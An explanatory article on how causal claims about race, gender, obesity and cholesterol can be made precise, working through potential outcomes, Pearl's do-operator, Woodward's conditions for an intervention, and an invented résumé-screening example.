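# Causal claims about race, gender and other variables that cannot be cleanly manipulated

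## Why it is hard to say what changing someone's race or gender would mean

Causal inference is the study of how to work out, from data and background knowledge, what difference one thing makes to another. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call it the science of understanding the consequences of interventions. An intervention is a change made to one variable from outside the system under study, whose consequences one then traces, as when a doctor gives a patient a drug and monitors their blood pressure. On this view, a causal claim is a claim about what would happen if something changed. The idea suits drugs well but suits race, gender, obesity and total cholesterol much less well, because no single action sets any of them, and it is often unclear what change a speaker has in mind when saying that one of them made a difference. Researchers have argued for decades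 about whether such claims make sense and, if so, what they mean.

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses software to score job applicants based only on the name, school and work history on their résumés. The employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. A Black applicant scores 61 and hears nothing. Would the employer have interviewed her if she had been of another race?

### The basic tools

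Let X be the applicant's race, simplified to two values, with 1 for Black and 0 for white, and let Y be 1 if she is called for an interview and 0 if she is not. Each applicant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what would happen to her as a Black applicant, and Y(0) is what would happen to her as a white one. The effect of race on her is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Most studies therefore try to estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. An average effect of −0.1 would mean that ten fewer applicants in every hundred would get an interview if all were Black than if all were white.

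Anyone with access to résumé-scoring software can run it again on an edited résumé and compare the two scores. The comparison shows how the software treats a different file, but someone still has to decide which file the applicant would have had if their race or gender had been different.

An average also doesn't answer the applicant's question, because she is asking after the outcome is known. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet. A player is offered $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, guesses heads and loses. Before the flip, both guesses were equally good, so the average effect of guessing heads rather than tails is zero. But given that the coin landed tails, guessing heads cost the player $10,000, and the applicant is asking about this second kind of effect.

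A condition called consistency connects potential outcomes to real data. It holds when the outcome we observe for a person equals her potential outcome under the treatment she actually received. For example, if a Black applicant got no interview, then Y(1) = 0 for her. Wang and colleagues point out that consistency assumes the treatment is one definite thing, not several versions recorded under the same value. Their stock example of a treatment that fails this test is obesity as a cause of heart disease.

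A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects. One plausible graph for the screening case has arrows from race to name and school, from school to work history, and from name, school and work history to the interview. School is then a mediator, a variable through which race affects the outcome. A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. Parents' wealth, for example, may affect both which school an applicant attends and how much unpaid work experience she can afford, so it would confound the relation between school and interview.

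It can be hard to say whether a variable confounds the effect of race or is itself affected by race. Health researchers who compare racial groups usually adjust for socioeconomic position, and *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* describes two ways to interpret the result. Position at birth may be a confounder, because of the social and historical processes that came before it, while position in adulthood is more plausibly something that race has already influenced. The regression estimate is the same under either interpretation, but its meaning changes. If position is a confounder, the difference that remains after adjustment is the effect of race with confounding removed. If race has influenced position, the remaining difference is only the part of the effect that does not operate through income and education.

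A structural causal model replaces the arrows with equations, one for each variable, and adds unobserved background factors. Here is one for the applicant, with all its numbers made up:

- N = X. The name is one that mostly Black people bear (1) or it is not (0).
- S = 1 if U ≥ 1 + X, and otherwise 0. S is attendance at a selective school, and U stands for family circumstances that nobody recorded. Black children need better circumstances to get in.
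- W = 3 + S. W is years of relevant experience.
- Score = 50 + 10S + 5W − 4N, and Y = 1 if the score reaches 70.

Suppose that U = 1 for her. With X = 1, the equations give her actual score of 61. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the operation do(X = 0) replaces whatever determined X with the value 0 and leaves every other equation unchanged. The table shows the result, alongside the result of also holding her school and work history at their original values.

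| | Name (N) | Selective school (S) | Years of experience (W) | Score | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she is, X = 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 61 | no |
| do(X = 0) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 80 | yes |
| do(X = 0), with S and W held at her own values | 0 | 0 | 3 | 65 | no |

The total effect of race includes every route from race to the outcome, and here it is 19 points and an interview. A direct effect is what remains when the intermediate variables are held fixed. With school and work history fixed, it is 4 points, all due to the name, and she still gets no interview. If the name is fixed too, the effect is zero, because the software has no other access to her race. The meaning of "direct" therefore depends on which variables are held fixed. According to a 2020 essay in Phenomenal World, quantitative social scientists usually try to remove the results of residential segregation and unequal wealth in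 order to isolate the effect of race on one particular decision.

### Four complaints behind one phrase

The calculation worked because the model's notation allows X to be 0 for this woman. Wang and colleagues remark that structural models typically assume that interventions on all their variables are well-defined, but for race that assumption is disputed. According to *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, many authors deny that race or ethnicity is a well-defined intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, a critique of intervention-based methods, lists "states" that such methods supposedly cannot treat as causes for a similar reason: obesity, high cholesterol, hypertension, carrying the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene, and male gender. These states are very different from one another, and people who call them "not well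 defined" may have any of four complaints in mind.

One difficulty is that nobody can carry out the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the moon to show why practical impossibility need not matter. Nobody can alter the moon's distance from the earth, yet the moon causes the tides, and Newtonian theory tells us what the tides would be if its pull were different. Researchers disagree about whether anyone actually requires interventions to be feasible. Tyler VanderWeele and co-authors objected that epidemiologists who work with potential outcomes require only well-defined interventions, whether or not humans could perform them. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, conceded that the approach does not logically require feasibility. They added that its teachers mostly use feasible examples, and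 that the approach leaves the notion of an intervention "entirely unclear".

A different complaint is that one could make the change in several ways, with different results. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical example in which a medium level of total cholesterol goes with a 0.1 probability of heart disease if it consists of much HDL and little LDL, and a 0.8 probability if the proportions are reversed. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect. Consistency rules out this kind of ambiguity, which can arise even when each change would be easy to make. In the applicant's case, "had she been white" might describe a girl with lighter skin in the same family or a girl who grew up in a white family across town, and the two childhoods could lead to different schools.

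How much it matters that a trait can be changed in several ways depends on the outcome. In *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins reject "the effect of becoming obese" on heart attacks as too vague. They then consider employers who decide whom to interview after looking at a résumé and a photograph. The treatment in that case is obesity as the employer perceives it, so how the applicant became obese may not matter. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, goes further and argues that no effect is undefined just because there are many ways to change obesity. He takes do(obesity = x) to mean a hypothetical minimal change that leaves everything else intact, even if that change is hard to imitate with diet or exercise.

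The complaint about race and neighbourhood is more basic than the choice of method, because one cannot change race without also changing its supposed effects, or things the comparison is supposed to hold fixed. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) discusses a prosecutor reading the file of an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. If the arrestee were white instead of Black, the location on paper would be the same, but his presence there would be unexpected. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whom Leavitt quotes, conclude that racial and nonracial features "co-constitute the category of race". They are describing a constitutive relation, in which one thing is part of what another is, whereas a causal graph represents one thing as causing another.

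If they are right, the arrow from race to school in the applicant's graph is a mistake, and the last row of the table describes changing one part of her race while holding another part fixed. Describing the method more exactly would not help, because the objection is that race and schooling were never wholly separate, unlike cholesterol and heart disease, which are separate however cholesterol is changed. Leavitt accepts much of this account of race but rejects the conclusion that race has no causal effect, arguing that who counts as Black or white depends on descent, which can stay the same while neighbourhoods and records vary.

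Finally, the changed individual might no longer be the same individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven. We have no coherent idea of turning a raven into a lizard while it remains the same creature, even though anyone can write an equation containing that variable. If an applicant's race consists in her ancestry, she would need different ancestors to be white, and many people would say that the child of different ancestors is somebody else. If they are right, Y(0) is undefined for this woman rather than merely unknown. Averaging does not help, since the average effect is an average of such individual differences. This objection is weaker if race consists in how other people classify a person, because the same woman may be classified as Black in one country and as something else in another.

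In practice, writers mix these objections. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, call it "conceptually ambiguous" to ask what would have happened to a female test-taker had she been male. "Ambiguous" suggests that the change could be made in several ways. But the school of thought they side with, as they describe it, objects that no one can meaningfully assign a person to a different race or gender, which sounds more like impossibility or a worry about identity. The difference matters because the objections need different answers. A good theory of the system is enough to answer the objection about feasibility. If the change could be made in several ways, the researcher has to specify which one is meant. Neither step answers the claim that race and schooling are not separate things. A researcher can avoid the identity objection by changing the résumé instead of the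 person, and *Inferential challenges* mentions race on a job application as an exception that some authors accept as well-defined. The answer then concerns how an employer responds to a file, and whether that is still an answer about the person is open to dispute.

### Where "because of race" has to mean something

Some causal claims about race and gender are harder to interpret than others. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* defends the potential-outcomes approach against the charge that it forbids calling race or sex a cause. It argues that excluding them from causal statements altogether would be "very strange". But numerical claims need care, such as that a certain group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of some disease had they been Afro-Caribbean. Educational testing has a similar problem. Testers flag a question as suspect when people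 of equal ability but different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Suk and Lyu stress that this difference is an association. To call the question unfair to girls, and to repair it, testers need to know what about being a girl made the difference.

Discrimination law uses the same causal language. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race", and courts have their own tests for applying those words. If race cannot be a cause in the statisticians' sense, either "because of" has a different meaning in the statute or the usual statistical evidence measures the wrong thing. Kohler-Hausmann, in a passage that Leavitt quotes, takes the second view and concludes that "racial discrimination cannot be defined as the treatment effect of race".

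Counterfactual fairness, one of computer scientists' best-known definitions of fair software, requires that a prediction about a person would have been the same if that person's race, gender or other protected attribute had been different. To apply it to the screening software, an auditor has to choose a row of the table. If the auditor lets school and work history change along with race, the applicant's score rises from 61 to 80 and she gets an interview. If only the name changes, the score moves by 4 points and the employer's decision stays the same.

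## What makes an action an intervention

Both rows the auditor can choose between start from do(X = 0), which is an operation on equations. Outside the model, people swap names on résumés, delete columns of data and pass laws. Whether any of these acts changes an applicant's race, or only something connected with it, depends on what counts as an intervention. There are four main answers to that question.

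### Free acts, treatments and new equations

On the agency view that the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended in 1993, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. For example, a barometer's needle drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both the drop and the storm. If someone freely pushed the needle down, a storm would be no more likely, so the drop does not cause the storm.

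In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Woodward objects that even a free act can make something look like a cause when it is not. An experimenter might freely choose to set a barometer needle to match the air pressure, and the needle would still predict storms. A doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because being treated raises their hopes. The agency view also has trouble with causes that nobody controls, such as the friction between continental plates that led to the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Menzies and Price answered that the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate. Woodward replies that a model resembles the plates in the relevant sense only if the same causal processes are at work in both, so the account of resemblance already relies on causation.

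The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland based their view of causes on the randomised trial. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, quotes Holland's rule that causes are "only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". "In principle" means that practical obstacles don't matter. As Dong reads Holland, a treatment is a substance or operation that one can define and apply independently of the person who receives it. An attribute, such as being a woman, is part of what the person is, and nobody can change it without changing other characteristics too. Dong finds the rule too strict because it excludes every attribute, including mass and chemical composition, which scientists routinely treat as causes.

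Pearl, whose do-operation replaces an equation, assumes that each equation stands for a separate mechanism, which one could disrupt without disturbing the rest, and he does not require any account of who or what does the disrupting. This gives a clear meaning to the difference between a causal model and a summary of correlations. Let X be family income, Y school quality and Z a test score, with made-up numbers:

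- Y = 2X + U
- Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + (3U + V). A model made up of the first equation and this new one fits any data on income, schools and scores exactly as well as the original. The two models differ only in what they predict about interventions. If someone raises school quality by one unit and leaves income alone, the score rises by 3 in the original model and does not change in the new one.

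### Woodward's four conditions

Pearl's operation doesn't specify what sort of event could carry it out. Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003) describes such an event as a variable I that intervenes on X with respect to an outcome Y. Baumgartner quotes the book's four conditions on I in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, and it is easy to find actions that violate each of them.

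1. I causes X. A doctor who writes a prescription that the patient never collects has not intervened on whether the patient takes the drug.
2. I acts as a switch for all the other causes of X, so that while I is on, they make no difference to X. Researchers who pay randomly chosen families an extra $500 a month break this condition if X is total income, because wages still affect it.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. The doctor with the useless drug breaks this one, because the act of treating someone affects recovery without going through the drug.
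4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts along a path that avoids X. A doctor who gives a new drug only to the fitter patients breaks it, since fitness helps them recover whatever the drug does.

An action that meets all four conditions is an ideal intervention. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible ideal intervention on X would change Y or its probability. The size of the effect is the difference between the values Y would take under two settings of X in the same circumstances.

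Under this definition, any process with the right causal properties can be an intervention, whether or not a person carries it out, although Woodward (2000) called an intervention an "idealized experimental manipulation". Scientists speak of a natural experiment when an intervention occurs without human action. Allotting school places by lottery machine could qualify, but a head teacher's decisions after meeting the parents probably would not, even if she chooses freely.

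The second condition matters less than the others. *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter and Sekatskaya, 2024) omits it on the ground that the theory works without it. A soft intervention adds to X's other causes without overriding them, as the random payments to families do. Researchers can still use such payments to learn how money affects children's health, for example, because who receives them is random and so unrelated to the families' other circumstances.

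Dong therefore distinguishes ideal interventions from well-defined ones. An intervention is well-defined for a study if the effect being studied has a sufficiently determinate value under conceivable ideal interventions, and if researchers can work out that value from the intervention they actually have. The payments may meet both conditions without being ideal. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" is too ambiguous to be well-defined, even when the intervention is ideal.

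### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers call an action fat-handed, or ham-handed, if it also changes the outcome by a route that doesn't go through the variable it targets. Exercise is a fat-handed way to change weight when the outcome is mortality, because it lowers weight but also strengthens the heart. The same exercise programme is a valid intervention on weight when the outcome is the fuel an aircraft burns to carry the person. Whether an action counts as an intervention on weight therefore depends on the outcome being studied.

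Suppose one trial uses exercise and another uses diet, both produce the same weight loss, and over some years deaths fall by 5 per 1,000 in the first trial and by 3 per 1,000 in the second. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman took differences of this kind as a sign that interventions on obesity are not well-defined. Dong answers that the difference might come entirely from side routes, the ways exercise and diet affect deaths other than through weight. If other studies showed that exercise prevents 3 deaths per 1,000 without any change in weight, and that the diet prevents 1, then both trials would imply that the weight loss itself prevented 2. (These numbers are invented, and the subtraction assumes that the effects add up.) Researchers could also measure something along the side route, such as heart fitness, and adjust for it. Dong admits that in practice they may have no reliable way of doing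 either. Even so, a fat-handed action, one that also affects the outcome through side routes, is a source of bias, much like confounding, and does not by itself show that the targeted variable has no definite effect.

### The moon, and how far "conceivable" may stretch

The example of the moon and the tides is hard to fit to Woodward's conditions. Shifting the moon would probably require moving another massive body, which would pull on the oceans too. Every physically possible way of changing the moon's distance may therefore be fat-handed. Woodward replies that we can still use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen if only the distance changed. Tidal force falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the moon's distance would reduce its tidal force to an eighth. For Woodward, an intervention is "possible" in the relevant sense if we can describe it coherently and use a well-grounded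 theory to say what would follow.

Pearl's operation seems to require even less. Let X be 1 if an animal is a kitten and 0 if it is a lizard, let Y be 1 if it is warm-blooded, and write Y = X. Changing X in the equation changes Y, so being a kitten counts as a cause of warm-bloodedness. Some philosophers accept that result. Others, with whom Woodward has some sympathy, would prefer a claim about genes and biochemical pathways, which one could imagine altering in a single animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Alexander Reutlinger objects to the extra requirement, arguing that we can imagine a small miracle setting X to a new value and that this does everything Woodward's intervention does. Yet in at least one case Pearl also seems to want more than a change of symbol. Pearl writes that if a model includes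 the whole universe, interventions disappear because "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction".

Woodward's standard is more useful for disputed cases because it can rule some of them out, but it is hard to meet outside physics. Dong points out that the social and medical sciences rarely have rigorous laws, so researchers there must rely on what they know about mechanisms. In the rejected applicant's case, they know more about some mechanisms than others. They can study how recruiters react to names or read the software's scoring rule, but they have no theory close to Newton's for working out how her whole childhood would have gone had she been white.

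### The charge of circularity

Intervening on something means causing it to change, so a definition of causation in terms of interventions already contains the idea of causing. Woodward agrees with critics who raise this point, and adds that they understate the problem because the other conditions for an intervention are causal too. He argues that the definition is still not viciously circular, though he does not claim that it reduces causation to anything simpler. Checking whether I is an intervention on X with respect to Y requires knowing how I affects X and whether I has other links to Y, but not whether X affects Y. If we had to know that already, nobody could learn anything new from an experiment. Pearl's definition is more open to the charge of circularity because it requires every other mechanism to stay intact, apparently including any mechanism connecting X to Y.

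A circular account can also conflict with rival accounts. On Woodward's view, a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, because watering it would have kept it alive. On theories that require a transfer of energy from cause to effect, the failure is not a cause.

Menzies and Price wanted to reduce causation to agency. They argued that we learn what "bringing about" means by doing it, much as we learn "red" from samples. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price thinks it better to give up that ambition and instead explain why creatures who act come to use causal concepts. He still holds that causal judgements depend on the judge's position. Suppose a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. The patient would have lived if a stranger from a distant city had brought the medicine, but we don't blame the stranger, because nobody treats that visit as a serious possibility.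 Woodward concedes that this brings a small subjective element into ordinary causal claims, while Price thinks subjectivity is much more fundamental to them. Even a small subjective element matters for race, because two people can agree on every fact about a hiring decision and still disagree about its cause if one treats the history of segregation as a fixed background and the other treats it as something that could have gone differently.

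Woodward's approach poses a practical difficulty for an auditor because testing one causal claim requires other causal knowledge. For example, she cannot say that a new name changed only the race a recruiter perceived until she knows what else the name conveys.

### Variables that overlap by definition

The four conditions assume that the variables in a model are separate. But total cholesterol is the sum of HDL and LDL, so any action that raises it must raise at least one of the two, and each of them affects heart disease. Taken literally, the 2003 conditions imply that every action on total cholesterol is fat-handed, and so that total cholesterol could never cause anything.

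Baumgartner used the same reasoning against a popular view of the mind. On that view, a decision supervenes on a brain state without being identical to it, which means that the decision cannot change unless the brain state does. The brain state causes an arm to move. Since nobody can change the decision without changing the brain state, no intervention on the decision with respect to the movement is possible, and on this reasoning decisions never cause arms to move.

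Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. The final version of that paper appeared in 2015, and its amendment changes the last two conditions. In Baumgartner's reconstruction they become:

- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.
- I is statistically independent of every cause of Y, except for causes on a path through X or through a variable related to X in one of those two ways.

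Under the amendment, a researcher who tests whether X causes Y also no longer has to hold those related variables fixed. She can count total cholesterol as the target of an intervention even though LDL changes with it. This fits ordinary practice, since researchers accept that pills have effects even though nobody can give a patient a pill while keeping its chemicals out of the patient's body. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, makes the general point that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes whatever realises it at the same time, and that this lower-level change is not a confounder.

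The exception is narrow. Ordinary causes and correlates of X must still be held fixed, so a diet that changes both cholesterol and blood pressure does not count as an intervention on cholesterol if blood pressure has its own effect on the heart. The exception also does not specify how a total is made up, so a medium cholesterol level remains as ambiguous as before.

Woodward also proposed a test for such overlaps, which he calls independent fixability. A set of variables passes if interventions could produce every combination of their values. Total cholesterol, HDL and LDL fail because nobody can have an HDL of 50, an LDL of 100 and a total of 200.

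Philosophers still dispute whether the amendment saves mental causation. Baumgartner replies that total cholesterol is nothing more than its two parts, whereas a decision is supposed to be something beyond the brain state, so the brain state might still be the actual cause. Gebharter and Sekatskaya construct a version of the argument against mental causation that grants independent fixability. They avoid its conclusion only by treating the tie between mind and brain as probabilistic.

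Race raises the same issue in a different form. Baumgartner uses supervenience and definition to stand for a wider family of relations that includes constitution. If growing up in a certain kind of neighbourhood is part of being Black, then the amended conditions allow an intervention on race to change the neighbourhood too. If neighbourhood is separate from race and only correlated with it, an action that changes both is fat-handed. The conditions give no way to choose between these descriptions. Dong similarly argues that people who disagree over whether race includes upbringing, or whether it depends on ancestry by definition, have different changes in mind when they imagine an ideal intervention on race, and that these changes may have different effects. Dong concludes that researchers should by default avoid using race as a cause unless they first make the concept more precise.

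### Five actions

In a blinded drug trial, a coin flip decides whether each patient gets the drug or a dummy pill. If every patient takes the assigned pill, the coin flip is close to an ideal intervention on taking the drug with respect to recovery. If some patients refuse, it is still an ideal intervention on the offer, but only a soft one on taking the drug. It is not necessarily an intervention on the variables the drug affects. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure and also thins the blood is a fat-handed way of changing blood pressure with respect to strokes, because thinning the blood also affects stroke risk.

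A clinic that puts someone on a diet to lower his weight intervenes on what he eats. If the question is how weight affects his lifespan, the diet fails two conditions for an intervention on weight. Food also affects his arteries in ways that don't involve his weight, and his weight still depends on his genes and how much he moves.

Swapping the name on the rejected applicant's résumé is an almost perfect intervention on the name with respect to the software's score, because the auditor overrides whatever normally determines the name and changes nothing else in the file. The swap fails the first condition for an intervention on the applicant's race, because changing the file does nothing to her. With a human recruiter, the intended target is usually the recruiter's belief about her race. The swap changes that belief, but if the name also suggests a social class and the recruiter cares about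 class, the swap is fat-handed because it also affects the decision through class.

The effect of deleting the gender field from a dataset depends on what the developer does next. If the software still expects the field and she fills in "male" for everybody, she has intervened on the field by setting it to one value. If she retrains the software without the field, she has replaced the scoring rule, and the weights on the remaining fields may change. Neither step changes anybody's gender, or the career breaks and women's colleges recorded in other columns. In Pearl's notation, retraining replaces the equation for the score, whereas do(gender = male) would replace the equation for gender.

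A legislature that changes a school-funding law intervenes on the funding rules, but it may not intervene on school spending with respect to exam results. Legislators may have acted because results were already falling, which would break the fourth condition, and a change in local taxes may alter which families move into a district, which would break the third. The law does not intervene on race, but it can change the effects of race. Suppose the new law pays for the preparation that Black children lacked in the applicant's model, so that the rule for getting into a selective school changes from U ≥ 1 + X to U ≥ 1 for everyone. With U = 1, the applicant now gets in and gains a year of relevant experience. Her score is 50 + 10 + 20 − 4 = 76, so she gets the interview, although her race and name have not changed.

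## When the same value can be reached in several ways

An action can meet Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention and still have no single effect to measure if the variable it sets can reach the same value in more than one way. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when fixing a variable's value leaves open the values of the underlying factors that cause the outcome. This often happens with variables that researchers calculate from other measurements. Total cholesterol, for example, combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which protects against it.

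### One total, many risks

Suppose that a person's risk of heart disease follows this invented formula:

risk = 0.10 + 0.001(LDL − 100) − 0.001(HDL − 50)

Someone with an LDL of 100 and an HDL of 50 has a total cholesterol of 150 and a risk of 0.10. The table shows the risk if the total rises to 200, for different splits of the extra 50 points between LDL and HDL.

| Share of the increase | LDL | HDL | Risk | Change in risk |
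|---|---|---|---|---|
| All LDL | 150 | 50 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 70% LDL, 30% HDL | 135 | 65 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| Half each | 125 | 75 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 30% LDL, 70% HDL | 115 | 85 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| All HDL | 100 | 100 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

If a proportion p of the increase is LDL, the risk changes by 0.05(2p − 1), so the increase does harm when p is above one half and good when p is below it. Raising total cholesterol by 50 therefore has no single effect, even though in this example we know exactly how cholesterol affects the heart. A larger study would not help, and Dong points out that adjusting for one of the parts wouldn't either. If researchers hold LDL fixed, only HDL can raise the total, so they are measuring the effect of HDL instead of total cholesterol.

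Researchers may not even know that the parts exist. In the hypothetical population that Spirtes and Scheines describe, HDL and LDL are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. High HDL occurs in 20% of people and high LDL in 40%, independently. Among people with a medium total, the risk of heart disease is 10% for those with high HDL and 80% for those with high LDL. Nearly three-quarters of this group have high LDL, which implies that 61% of the group have heart disease. A drug that produced a medium total through only one of the two combinations would lead to a very different rate.

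A researcher asked about the effect of medium total cholesterol could report both possible results, average them using estimates of how likely each combination is, or say that she can't tell. She could also give one figure without warning that others are possible, which Spirtes and Scheines call misleading. They add that a randomised trial would produce this kind of answer. If the drug in the trial happened to raise HDL and lower LDL, the researchers would find a risk of 10%, and they could not tell from their results that another drug could have made it 80%.

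### What a trial measures when a treatment has versions

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) extends potential-outcomes notation to cover such cases. Y(a, k) is the outcome a person would have under treatment a in version k. If three surgeons perform an operation, Y(1, 2) is a patient's outcome if the second surgeon operates. The simpler Y(1) is safe to use if each patient would have the same outcome with any of the three, a condition known as treatment-variation irrelevance. If the surgeons' results differ, consistency can still hold in a more detailed form, in which a patient's observed outcome equals her potential outcome under the treatment and version she received.

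A trial can have a clear meaning even if nobody records the versions. Let K(1) be the surgeon a patient would get if assigned to surgery, and K(0) the version of the alternative she would get otherwise. VanderWeele and Hernán define the overall treatment effect as

E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]

Researchers can compare surgery, as the hospital actually organises it, with the alternative by tossing a coin to decide who has surgery. To compare two of the surgeons, they would also need to know who operated on whom and whether the surgeons treated similar patients.

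A trial could randomly choose people whose total cholesterol is to rise by 50 and let clinics use either a drug that raises only LDL or one that raises only HDL. If 70% of these people get the LDL drug and the rest get the HDL drug, their average risk rises from 0.10 to 0.12. If the split is reversed in a second trial in another city, average risk falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Both trials are sound, and each measures the overall effect of what its clinics did. The results seem to conflict only if we think of "raising cholesterol" as one treatment.

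Sometimes an average over versions is what people need. Patients often cannot choose their surgeon, and a health service that compares surgery with radiation cannot send everyone to its best surgeon. Similarly, *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes that donor livers differ in quality, whereas there is only one version of not having a transplant. The average remains a good guide as long as the mix of surgeons or livers stays about the same, but a hospital that hires better surgeons can no longer rely on the old figure.

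Versions can also cause confounding when treatment isn't assigned at random. For example, a patient's health plan might affect both whether she has surgery and which surgeon operates. VanderWeele and Hernán show that researchers who want the overall effect of surgery must adjust for the plan, even if it affects survival only through these two routes. Otherwise, patients whose plans give them access to the best surgeons might make up most of the surgery group, and surgery would look better than it would be for everybody.

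### Hernán and Taubman on obesity

In 2008 Hernán and Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality suffer from this kind of ambiguity. Such studies usually measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. For someone 1.75 metres tall, a BMI of 30 means weighing 92 kilograms and a BMI of 20 means weighing 61. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

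1. The effect of obesity on mortality is a comparison between the deaths that would occur in a group of people at one BMI and the deaths that would occur in the same group at another.
2. To learn about this from people who happen to have a BMI of 20, researchers need consistency. What happened to those people must be what would have happened if someone had set their BMI to 20.
3. The same person could reach a BMI of 20 by different methods, such as diet or exercise, and might have a different chance of dying after each.
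4. Observational studies record people's BMI but not how they came to have it.
5. "Mortality at a BMI of 20" therefore doesn't pick out one outcome. Consistency fails, and the comparison has no definite meaning.

Hernán and Taubman, quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, call the outcome at a BMI of 20 "too vague a concept". They suggest that researchers who want to inform policy should study habits such as diet and exercise instead. On this view, nobody should say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year, but one could say, using the paper's made-up figures, that exercise would prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, diet 50,000 and liposuction none.

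Different methods of losing weight might lead to different mortality for two reasons. The methods might be fat-handed, in which case Dong's remedy is to correct for their side effects. Or they might leave people with different bodies at the same BMI. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* asks whether people who have hypothetically lost weight have lost it from the waist, the hips or both, and notes that current evidence suggests the consequences would differ. Only this second possibility resembles the problem with LDL and HDL. It is also harder for a defender of BMI to answer, because it would remain even if no method of losing weight had side effects.

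In a 2016 article that asked whether water kills, Hernán required interventions to be "sufficiently well-defined", not perfectly precise. The question of whether drinking fresh water kills is unclear because it doesn't specify how much water or where it comes from. It is clearer to ask about a swig from the Broad Street pump, the source of a deadly cholera outbreak in London in 1854. Hernán recommended adding such details "until no meaningful vagueness remains". The cup's colour can stay unspecified because it doesn't affect the drinker's health.

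Whether vagueness is meaningful depends on what people know. A Victorian doctor who blamed cholera on bad air would have seen no reason to specify which pump water came from. In another passage that *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes, Hernán had earlier written that well-defined counterfactual outcomes require "a widely shared consensus about the relevant interventions". Such a consensus can be wrong, so researchers can think they have specified a treatment well enough and later discover that they had not. Hernán therefore stresses that people need knowledge of their subject to ask causal questions as well as to answer them. He gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a question that is often taken for granted.

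### Pearl's defence of obesity as a cause

Pearl denies that consistency can fail. If X already had the value x, then do(X = x) changes nothing, so the outcome must be the one that actually occurred. In the rejected applicant's model, for example, do(X = 1) gives a score of 61, the score she already had. Pearl therefore calls consistency a theorem about counterfactuals. He notes that it also holds in the philosophical theory that a counterfactual concerns the possible world closest to ours, since no world is closer to ours than our own.

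Pearl argues that Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the tools for producing it. In his view, the side effects of diet and exercise are not effects of the state they produce. On the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), he compares their argument to concluding from the imperfections of telescopes that stars do not move.

Pearl's theorem is correct, but it proves consistency only within a model, and a researcher takes consistency for granted when choosing the model's variables. Suppose an equation makes the risk of heart disease depend on total cholesterol and never mentions LDL or HDL. Consistency holds in that model, as it does in every structural model. The model is still wrong, because two people with the same total can have different risks even if they are alike in every other way the model includes. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*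 makes the related point that structural models imply consistency for interventions on every variable in the diagram, whereas researchers who use potential outcomes need to assume it only for the exposure they are studying.

Pearl also appeals to examples from ordinary science. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, yet we talk about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Doctors also talk about the effects of blood pressure without naming a way to change it. These examples show that a variable can have a definite effect even though there are many ways to change it. But tyre pressure is a useful cause because the ride is much the same however the tyre reached that pressure. This isn't true of every variable, since the risk of heart disease at a given level of total cholesterol does depend on how that level was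 reached.

Pearl concedes that BMI is only "a coarse proxy of obesity" and that obesity should ideally be a vector, a list of measurements. The list might include fat around the waist, fat around the hips and muscle. Setting every item on it could have a definite effect on mortality even if setting BMI does not. Hernán and Taubman's argument was about BMI, so Pearl has defended the effects of obesity by describing obesity in more detail than the studies they criticised did.

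Pearl also allows for incomplete instructions such as "paint the wall red or blue". He says these generally produce a range of values, which only further assumptions can reduce to one. "Raise total cholesterol to 200" is one such instruction. In the invented example, the risk could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, or in a wider range if one part may fall while the other rises.

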